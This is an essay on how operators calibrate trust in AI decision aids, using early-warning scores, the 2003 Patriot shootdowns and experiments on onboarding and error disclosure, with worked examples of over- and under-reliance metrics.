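# How operators can tell when to trust an AI system in use

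## What calibrated trust means and what an operator has to notice

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems work beside a person who makes the final decision. For example, software marks suspicious areas on a scan and a radiologist decides what they are, or a program recommends granting a loan and a bank officer approves or refuses it. This person, the operator, has to choose whether to accept, check or override each output, generally before anyone knows whether it is right. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem to the 1980s, when studies of computer-based decision aids found users following plainly wrong advice, and when operators' distrust of their control systems contributed to several accidents. This work led to the goal of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can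 do, ideally case by case.

Some hospital nurses work with an early-warning tool, software that scores ward patients for the risk of suddenly getting worse. One such tool, AgileMD's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, is on the US market, cleared as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each time someone documents a vital sign for an adult ward patient, the software computes a new score for the risk of death or transfer to intensive care. Nurses and doctors see the score and its trend in the electronic health record. The software doesn't start treatment, and AgileMD warns against basing any treatment on the score alone. When the score is high, the nurse can call the hospital's rapid response team, go to the bedside and check, or carry on with other work. The nurse has the same options when the score is low, though it rarely feels like there is a choice to make.

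*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six such tools on 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System. eCART did best, though the ranking calls for some caution because AgileMD is among the paper's listed affiliations. Even so, at the threshold for high risk, only 23.3% of eCART's alerts came before a death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The published rates imply that of 1,000 scores, each drawn at random from a different stay, about 20 cross the threshold. Roughly five of those precede a deterioration, and another six deteriorations follow scores below the threshold. The nurse would like to identify those five among the 20 alerts and those six among the 980 lower scores.

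### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on automation distinguishes trust, reliance and trustworthiness, which people conflate in everyday speech. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the operator does with the system's output. Trustworthiness is the system's actual capability for the task.

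Lee and See place trust in the middle of a sequence. Beliefs about the system feed the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. A nurse with nine patients may go along with a low score despite doubting it, because there is no time to check on everyone, and a very self-assured colleague may disregard a score from a tool they both think well of. For such reasons, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Trust and reliance also diverged in a 1994 experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues recount, in which information about an expert system improved users' sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

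Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability with three notions, one of which is calibration, the overall match between the two. Based on the Yale figures, a nurse who expects about one in four high-risk eCART alerts to come true has well-calibrated trust. A nurse who expects nearly all of them to come true overtrusts the tool, and one who expects one in fifty to come true distrusts it.

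Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Another tool in the comparison, the Epic Deterioration Index, had an AUROC of 0.856 at one campus and 0.727 at another. AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A nurse who has worked at both campuses and trusts the index about equally at each has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability has produced hardly any difference in trust.

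Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Functional specificity concerns the parts. The FDA (2026) cleared a new version of the Etiometry Platform, intensive-care software that calculates four risk indices. It cleared the index for inadequate oxygen delivery for some children and some adults, but the other three only for children up to the age of 12. Trusting the platform as a whole is therefore not specific enough for a doctor treating an adult. Temporal specificity concerns the moment. A ward nurse with high temporal specificity relies on a score that follows a fresh set of vital signs but gives the same score less weight six hours later.

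An operator can't catch errors through good calibration alone. Suppose a nurse knows that a tool is right 95% of the time and therefore accepts every output. The nurse's trust matches the tool's capability exactly, but the nurse still accepts all the wrong outputs. To catch one, the nurse needs resolution and specificity at the level of the single output, which requires some sign that this output differs from the others.

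Lee and See sort the information that could supply such signs into performance (what the automation has done and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). For eCART, these would be its record on this ward, the vital signs that determine a given score, and its restriction to adult ward patients. That restriction is part of what engineers call an operating envelope, the stated conditions under which tests have shown a system to work.

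### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with pilots who left the autopilot in charge while it crashed their Airbus A320, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. On the ward, misuse is skipping a check because the score is low, and disuse is dismissing alerts unread.

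False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley say there are so many because the people who set alarm thresholds often ignore the base rate, which is how often the event to be detected occurs. In the Yale figures, eCART's score stays below the high-risk line 98.4% of the time when no deterioration follows. But only about 1.1% of scores precede a deterioration, so the small error rate applies to a very large number of uneventful cases and yields three false alarms for every true one. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports the same complaint about a non-AI tool, NEWS2, the simple points-based score that is standard in English hospitals. Edelson and colleagues expect staff to ignore tools with many false alarms, and they expect tools that miss cases to give a false sense of security, though one tool can do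 both.

Automation bias is one cause of misuse. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe it as using automated cues in place of one's own search for information. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The nurse who calls the response team for a visibly well patient because of the score makes an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because there is no alert to question, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) notes that the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine indicates that a case is normal. Complacency, a related term, means poor monitoring of automation while other tasks compete for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency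 and bias in human use of automation*, found it in experts as well as novices.

### Five kinds of trouble

A wrong output can have quite different origins, and the origin determines what, if anything, the operator could notice.

A malfunction is a failure of the software or of the equipment around it. Some malfunctions are obvious because the score field is blank or shows an error message. The dangerous ones leave the display looking normal. If the link to the patient record drops and yesterday's score stays on the screen, the patient may look stable to the nurse. Lee and See cite a similar case aboard the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

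An unfamiliar input differs from the cases the system learned from, though the system itself is working normally. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and they call a system brittle when its performance falls sharply after a small or unfamiliar change. Some unfamiliar inputs are easy to recognise. AgileMD cautions that eCART is not cleared for children, intensive care or outpatient settings, so a nurse who sees a score for a 15-year-old has the information needed to distrust it. Edge cases are harder to recognise because they are rare but still within the system's stated scope. For example, an adult with a transplanted heart normally has a fast resting pulse because surgery has cut the nerves that would slow it. Such a patient meets every condition on the label, but the training data may have included too few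 similar patients for the model to handle the pulse correctly.

Bad data means wrong, missing or outdated values, though the patient may be ordinary. The records behind early-warning scores are often late or inconsistently documented, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026), and clinicians often notice subtle signs before the data reflect them. eCART uses only values that a health professional has confirmed. This keeps out false readings from a loose sensor but causes a delay, so the bedside monitor can show oxygen falling while the score still uses the last confirmed reading. An operator who opens the underlying values may find clues that the score doesn't show, such as an old timestamp or a heart rate of 8 where someone meant 80.

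An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or planted to make the system err. An intruder in the hospital's record system might change several laboratory values slightly, keeping each within the plausible range, until a patient's score drops below the threshold. These changes can be harder to notice than accidental errors, which are sometimes absurd, because an attacker can choose values that look normal and a nurse in the middle of a shift has little reason to suspect an attack.

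An extraneous factor is something irrelevant to the task that changes the output. A common example is a model for reading X-rays that responds to the marker a particular hospital puts on its films. Similarly, if the sickest patients in the ward model's training records were mostly in units that used a certain charting template, the model may raise the score of anyone whose nurse uses that template. This can happen even when the data are accurate, the patient is typical and the software runs as built. Detecting the influence would require comparing two patients who differ only in the template, which nobody on the ward gets to do.

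Operators cannot see much of this trouble because a model of this sort returns a number for any input in the right format. Unless its developers have added a separate check, no step in the calculation tests whether the input resembles anything in the training data. A score of 12 for a patient unlike any before looks the same as a score of 12 for the most routine case. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system, given an input from outside its sample, makes a confident but false prediction of low risk that a busy clinician does not question.

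An operator therefore has to detect such an error by checking the output against the raw data, the system's known scope or the patient. The FDA clearance for Etiometry carries a warning to review the primary data and not to base decisions on the indices alone. A ward nurse can check fairly easily because the patient is nearby, but a loan officer who sees only the figures that went into the model has much less to check against. Later outcomes are of limited help because care changes them. If the nurse responds to an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or it may have saved the patient's life, and the record can look the same in both cases.

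### Measuring reliance

Two ratios describe how well an operator separates good outputs from bad ones:

Over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured over-reliance this way when they gave people 12 loan applications to decide, four of which came with a wrong recommendation. Both ratios treat every output as either right or wrong, so using them with a risk score requires first choosing a threshold and an outcome.

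Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are right. The operator accepts 98% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Right outputs (950) | Wrong outputs (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 931 | 40 |
| Operator overrides | 19 | 10 |

The operator overrides 19 of the 950 right outputs, so under-reliance is 2%, and accepts 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so over-reliance is 80%. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the joint accuracy of operator and system by adding the correct acceptances to the correct overrides. If every override of a wrong output corrects it and every override of a right one makes it wrong, the two together are right 931 + 10 = 941 times, compared with 950 for the system alone.

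An operator who hardly ever rejects a good output has thus made matters worse, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Human involvement raises accuracy only when

(1 − over-reliance) × share of wrong outputs > under-reliance × share of right outputs.

With under-reliance at 2%, this operator would have to catch 19 of the 50 errors for helpful overrides to match harmful ones, which means reducing over-reliance from 80% to 62%. That balance is harder to reach when the system is more accurate. If 990 of the 1,000 outputs were right and the operator's two rates stayed the same, about 20 overrides would do harm and two would help.

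The assumption about overrides holds when there are only two options, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. With more options, an operator can replace one mistake with another, which lowers the pair's accuracy further. The calculation also weights all errors equally, which few hospitals would do. If leaving a wrong output uncorrected did more than 1.9 times as much harm as overriding a correct one, the same operator would reduce total harm despite the lower accuracy.

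The acceptance rate alone is much less informative than the two ratios. The operator in the example accepts 971 outputs and overrides 29. The operator and the AI together would have been right 921 times if all 29 overrides had been of right outputs, and 979 times if all had been of wrong ones. Jakubik and colleagues make the same point with a weaker system. If it is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

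*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used over- and under-reliance roughly as defined above, and another ten used a pair of measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Schemmer's measures require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the AI's advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. Ideally, both equal 1.

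The argument for the newer measures is that a person's agreement with an AI is not evidence that the AI influenced the decision. If the nurse and the tool both judge a patient stable and both are wrong, the simple formula counts this as over-reliance, though the nurse might have decided the same without the tool. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that nobody can infer reliance from cases in which the person's first judgement already matched the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list for over- and under-reliance also divide by the number of initial disagreements, so percentages from different experiments may not be comparable.

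Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation is an artificial routine. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision first, and that people who do may cling to their first guess. On a ward, for example, the score is usually already on the screen. The simple ratios suit an operator at work better, as long as the operator remembers that they don't separate the system's influence from coincidence.

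Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI. An early study mentioned by Mehrotra and colleagues already defined trust calibration as the relation between users' reliance and the system's reliability. When researchers report better-calibrated trust, they may therefore have observed only a change in behaviour, which could equally come from time pressure or self-confidence. Benk and Sokol add that calibration requires someone to know which outputs were correct. The record shows, if imperfectly, whether a patient deteriorated within 24 hours. But for many of the decisions in which people now consult AI, such as what treatment a patient would want, there may be no agreed answer to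 calibrate against.

Proposals for helping the operator fall into four groups. The first is to teach operators where a system fails. The second is to have the system report its own limits, for instance through confidence scores or warnings about unfamiliar inputs. The third is to show operators the reasons behind each output. The fourth is to have designers build safeguards that work without the operator's judgement, on the view that safety should not rest on it at all.

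## Teaching operators where the system fails

Pilots learn to recognise when an instrument is giving a false reading. An aircraft's airspeed indicator compares the pressure of the oncoming air, which enters a forward-facing pitot tube, with the pressure of the still air outside, which enters through static ports. If ice seals the tube with air trapped inside, the needle responds to altitude instead of speed. The trapped pressure stays the same while the outside pressure falls in a climb, so the needle rises even when the aircraft's speed is steady. Pilots who know this pattern disregard the reading. Otherwise, they might raise the nose to slow down and stall the aircraft.

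In *Trust and Tech*, Chapa (2021), a US Air Force pilot, argues that operators should know enough about the technology behind an AI system to recognise its faults by their symptoms, without needing a developer's expertise. For example, one image-labelling model had learned to associate kitchens with women. It labelled 16% of the people cooking in kitchens as men, whereas human labellers had found men in 30% of the pictures. An operator who knows this can double-check any label on a kitchen scene. Chapa concedes that the people who discovered the fault were machine-learning specialists who knew what to look for.

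Teaching operators where a system fails is useful because many errors are systematic. They come from the training data or the design, so they recur in the same circumstances, and an operator can learn those circumstances once and use that knowledge for years. Teaching does not require changing the system, which matters when the system returns a confident number for any input. Operators also often have information that the software lacks, such as how the patient looks. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) proposes teaching operators about their own behavior as well, because people tend to take more risks with technology they consider safe.

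Aviation also shows what happens when the training comes late. Chapa recounts that in 1941 a US Army flying instructor told a trainee to leave the cockpit instruments alone because they were for airline pilots. By 1943, after bomber crews in England had found they could not manage without the instruments, every student had to pass an instrument flying test.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of operators who had not learned where their system fails involves the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, its software classifies it, and its launchers fire interceptors. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

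In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile crew below was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters, coming directly at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

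The British board of inquiry found many causes. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of its power supply, with no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all Coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and little idea of what else was in the air. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

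The board also listed training as a factor. Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and they practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft changed course. This resembles the pitot-tube case. A crew that knew how a descending aircraft could appear on the display when its IFF wasn't working would have had a reason to wait. Waiting would still have been a hard choice, because a real anti-radiation missile would have killed them.

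The second shootdown came on 2 April. After the loss of the Tornado, some units had put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars*. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a launcher fires as soon as it is ready. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley says the director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

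The Army knew from tests before the war that Patriot's software misclassified tracks, but Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that this information never made it into operator training or procedures. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had also weakened the crews' ability to keep track of everything else in the sky.

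The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had learned to trust the software. That trust would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to make some of them look like threats. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units were against friendly aircraft.

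Reviewers disagreed about how much of this to blame on the crews. Hawley thinks they did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the tactical director did not deserve the reprimand that the Army board recommended. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a military finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details.

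The Defense Science Board wanted new software and displays as well as training, to give operators more control. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing without an operator's explicit consent. It also put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses and taught crews how to question a classification. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when crews met unscripted situations they had not trained for. By then, Hawley had become more pessimistic about the whole approach. Hawley held that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, but was no longer sure what adequate training for supervising such a system would be.

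### What the operator has to learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe more precisely what operators need to learn. They call the line between the inputs an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. An operator's mental model, in this sense, is their idea of where that line runs, and they use it to decide whether to accept an output or to check or override it.

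A simple calculation shows how much operators gain from knowing where a system fails. Suppose that accepting a right output earns one point, accepting a wrong one loses four, and doing the task by hand earns nothing. If 80 of a system's 100 outputs are right, an operator who accepts them all earns 80 points and loses 80, for a total of zero. One who knows exactly where the system fails accepts only the 80 right outputs and scores 80. One who recognizes only half of the errors accepts the other 10 along with the right outputs and scores 40.

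Bansal and colleagues single out two properties that affect how easily people can learn the boundary, parsimony and stochasticity. A parsimonious boundary takes few features to describe, such as "wrong for patients with a transplanted heart" rather than a rule that combines age, sodium level, time since admission and two drugs. Stochasticity is the degree to which errors are random given those features. If an early-warning tool is wrong about every transplant patient, a nurse can ignore its score for them. If it is wrong about one in three, the nurse has to check three patients on average to find one error, and the rule will seem to fail twice as often as it holds.

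In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people worked on a simulated inspection task with an AI adviser and saw the result of each decision. They formed better mental models of the AI, and the human-AI team performed better, when the AI's errors were consistent and the boundary between its right and wrong answers was simple. The researchers therefore suggest that developers choosing between models consider more than accuracy, because a slightly less accurate model with predictable errors may serve its operator better.

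### Finding the weak regions and teaching them

Operators struggle to learn on their own where a system fails. A nurse whose tool is wrong about one kind of patient may see only two such patients in a year and never learn what happened to one of them. Developers, however, have thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and onboarding methods use these to identify in advance the kinds of cases the system gets wrong.

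Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automate the process in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. For each case, they start with the right answer, the AI's answer and an estimate of how people would use the AI without guidance. Software turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. An algorithm then searches for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by using the AI differently, for instance by ignoring it where they would usually follow it.

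Next, a language model describes each neighbourhood in words. It receives examples from inside and outside the neighbourhood and writes a description that fits only those inside. For a system that detects traffic lights, the description might be "highway scenes at night". The software then looks for cases that the description sorts wrongly, and the language model revises the wording to account for them.

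For each region, trainees then see a typical case with the AI's answer and make their own decision. After that, they learn the right answer, the description of the region and how well the AI performs there. Because they decide first, they discover whether their idea of the AI was mistaken.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks. When people had to say whether degraded road images contained a traffic light, onboarding raised their accuracy by about 5%. It had no clear effect when they answered exam questions with help from ChatGPT. People who received advice about when to rely on the AI, but no onboarding, did worse than those who had neither. *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) reports an earlier experiment in which people had to work out the lessons themselves from well-chosen examples. Their performance improved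 when they drew the right lessons.

Simply giving people the descriptions can also work. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told participants how an AI performed on particular subgroups of cases. Their studies involved 225 people, who looked for fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it was more accurate than they were.

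Some models fail in patterns too complex for anyone to memorise. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to predict the mistakes of a model that predicts whether a Californian earns more than $80,000. The tree grew to 517 nodes and was still only 66% accurate. The researchers decided that it would overwhelm participants, so they showed them a single figure for each person instead, the model's accuracy on similar individuals. All these methods are also limited to finding weak regions among the cases developers have collected. Developers could have used them to teach Patriot crews about the misclassifications seen in tests, but not about a kind of interference that no test had produced.

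### Practising with failures

Another approach is to let trainees see the system fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. One group met a few wrong diagnoses during training, while the other was only told that the aid might fail. People who had experienced failures looked up significantly more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, though many still checked less than they should have. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, those who followed it were mostly the ones who had been checking least.

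*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a period of smooth operation does. It also found that checking did not always prevent operators from following a wrong diagnosis. Some who followed one had skipped the readings that contradicted it, but others had looked at those readings and discounted them or failed to take them in.

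The type of failure operators experience in training also matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. For one group the automation worked perfectly, for another it misdiagnosed faults, and for a third it missed them. A week later all three groups met both kinds of failure. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow it when it misdiagnosed one. They had apparently learned that the aid could miss faults, but not that its diagnoses could be wrong. The differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test session.

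These experiments are small and use simulated plants, but they fit the experience of Patriot crews, who coped with rehearsed incidents and struggled with new ones. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, recommended training on scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such training may teach crews a general readiness to check, but it can't teach them what each future failure will look like.

### Disclosing error rates and limits

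Onboarding and failure training take time, so many organisations only state in the instructions how often the system is wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested the effect of such a statement. In their first experiment, 175 students classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy according to which of two cell colours predominated. A fictitious AI recommended an answer for each of 60 images. Its recommendations were correct for 50 images and wrong for the other ten, which were all the images with 40% dark and 60% light cells. One group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

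Students who had read the 20% figure made fewer errors on the ten critical images than those who had read nothing, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the assisted phase. The uninformed group followed the AI more as the task went on, while the warned group stayed cautious. The paper attributes the difference to the emphasis on error, although the two wordings did not produce significantly different results. The groups also did not differ significantly when they later classified images without the AI.

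Afterwards the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7%. The uninformed group came closest, with an average estimate of 22.3%, compared with 27.3% for those told of a 20% error rate and 35% for those told of 80% accuracy. Yet the uninformed group also followed the most errors, which illustrates the difference between calibration and resolution. The boundary between where the AI was right and where it was wrong was about as simple as one could devise, but telling students the error rate did not show them where it lay.

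The second and third experiments used a general warning about AI errors and biases. In the second, with 198 participants, the warning reduced people's tendency to keep making the AI's mistakes after they no longer had the AI. In the third, with 243 participants, the warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people who had worked without it throughout.

Behzad and colleagues obtained a similar result with the income task. Their 272 participants each judged 40 people and learned the right answer after every decision. Participants without AI were right 78.0% of the time. Those who saw the AI's suggestions scored 79.0%, and those who were also told that it was 80% accurate scored 79.6%. Neither improvement was significant, and accepting every suggestion would have given a score of exactly 80%. Telling participants the AI's accuracy raised the odds that they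 followed a suggestion by about 31%, but didn't make them noticeably better at choosing when to follow one. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy on similar individuals scored 81.5%, significantly better than the group without AI.

Telling operators where a system fails might be expected to help them more than telling them how often it fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, divided 418 people in the UK into five groups and gave each group a different introduction to an AI that assesses skin lesions for cancer. One introduction disclosed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion. Everyone then rated their trust in 15 predictions, and the researchers compared the ratings with six measures of how well the AI had performed.

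Compared with a minimal introduction, the disclosure made a significant difference to the calibration of case-by-case trust on three of the six measures. It made no significant difference to scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the system, after controlling for people's prior attitudes. Examples of good or bad predictions had little effect. The set of 15 cases that people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched performance, and the introductions accounted for about 3%. Part of that gap comes from the measure itself, because most of the benchmarks differed from set to set. The disclosure was also hard to use, because it told people that the AI was brittle but not how to tell which of the 15 predictions were affected.

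Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, possibly because participants never learned the true diagnoses. In contrast, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, gave 132 people the right answer after each of 256 images, and these people used the AI's help almost optimally. The researchers suggest that the feedback helped people build a good mental model of the AI, but they did not test this against their other explanations, such as people already being expert at recognising everyday objects.

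### When an update moves the boundary

The main objection to teaching operators where a system fails is that developers keep changing the system. An update can remove errors that the operator has learned to catch and introduce new ones in cases the operator no longer checks closely. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in a companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the human-AI team perform worse.

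In the earlier calculation, an operator who knows the boundary accepts the 80 right outputs and earns 80 points. Suppose an update then raises the system's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the 15 remaining errors all fall among the 20 cases the operator handles by hand, the score stays at 80 and can rise as the operator learns which of those cases are now safe to accept. But if ten of the errors fall among the 80 cases the operator has learned to accept, the operator accepts 70 right outputs and ten wrong ones, and the score drops to 30.

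Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example, that share is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. When they retrained models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, ordinary methods did not produce compatible updates.

Something similar has happened outside the laboratory, though not with AI. Christianson and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose new engine position changed the way the aircraft flew. Boeing added software that made it handle like the older 737, so airlines did not have to retrain their pilots extensively. When a sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots of two aircraft could not regain control. Everyone aboard both aircraft was killed, including 189 people on the first. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets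 alone* (2011), Hawley writes that even design changes meant to give operators more control created a need for more training, because they altered how crews used the Patriot system.

Defenders of teaching can reply that an update is a reason to teach operators again. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends keeping the design of upgradable systems consistent and telling existing users about any departure from it. Automated onboarding makes reteaching easier, since developers can rerun the search for weak regions on each new version and teach only what has changed. They can also limit the change itself. Bansal and colleagues add a training penalty for each new error on a case that the previous version got right, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. In their tests, some updates became considerably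 more compatible with little loss of accuracy.

This reply is persuasive for a system like an early-warning score, which has a narrow task and distinct versions, and whose users can be required by their employer to attend a course. It is much weaker for a general-purpose language model, whose failures are hard for people to predict and whose developer may replace it before anyone has worked out where it fails. Even under good conditions, the employer has to pay for the retraining. When Hawley's team tried a more demanding course with soldiers from an active Patriot unit, the results were positive. The Army then let units acquire the training equipment but did little to adopt the new teaching method, which the team had considered the most important part.

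## Having the system report its own limits

A nurse can know every documented weakness of an early-warning tool and still not know which patients its developer trained it on. Without seeing that data, the nurse can't check whether a new patient resembles the patients in it, and the answer can change each time the developer retrains the model. Many researchers therefore want the software to make the comparison and warn the operator when an input lies outside its training data.

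*Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), from the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme to develop systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to the people working with them. Jiangying Zhou, the programme's manager, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car reports that in such conditions it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The second reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. The passenger can weigh the second car's higher accuracy against its shorter record, since 99% of so few attempts amounts to about one error. DARPA's *CAML*, a summary of the programme, notes that machine-learning systems could not communicate how complete their training was for a given task, or which factors might influence their actions.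 The programme has since ended.

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023), a report by a committee advising the US Air Force, similarly says of AI models that "they do not know what they do not know". Dirt on a sensor or an update to its software can make incoming data differ from the training data, often so gradually that nobody notices. The committee wanted monitors that check running AI components for falling performance.

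Roboticists have gone furthest in working out what a system should report about its own limits. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that designers cannot identify everything in a robot's surroundings that affects its learned components. They conclude that proving safety is practically impossible without restrictive assumptions, so monitoring during operation is a core requirement. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) note that other engineers routinely calculate safety margins and say that robots should do the same for their own decisions. They propose five indicators: the expected outcome of the task, the quality of the robot's planning algorithm, the validity of its model and data, its fit with what the user wants, and its past experience. So far they have worked out detailed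 calculations for only the first two.

The report to the operator can be very simple. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot simulated its task 100 times in advance. Software compared the good results with the bad ones and converted the comparison into a rating on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The participant then read a line such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

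### Calibrated confidence

A system that classifies things usually reports its limits with a confidence score, which estimates how likely an output is to be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls the score perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level, the share of outputs that are right equals the confidence. For example, of 100 outputs with a confidence of 80%, 80 should be right.

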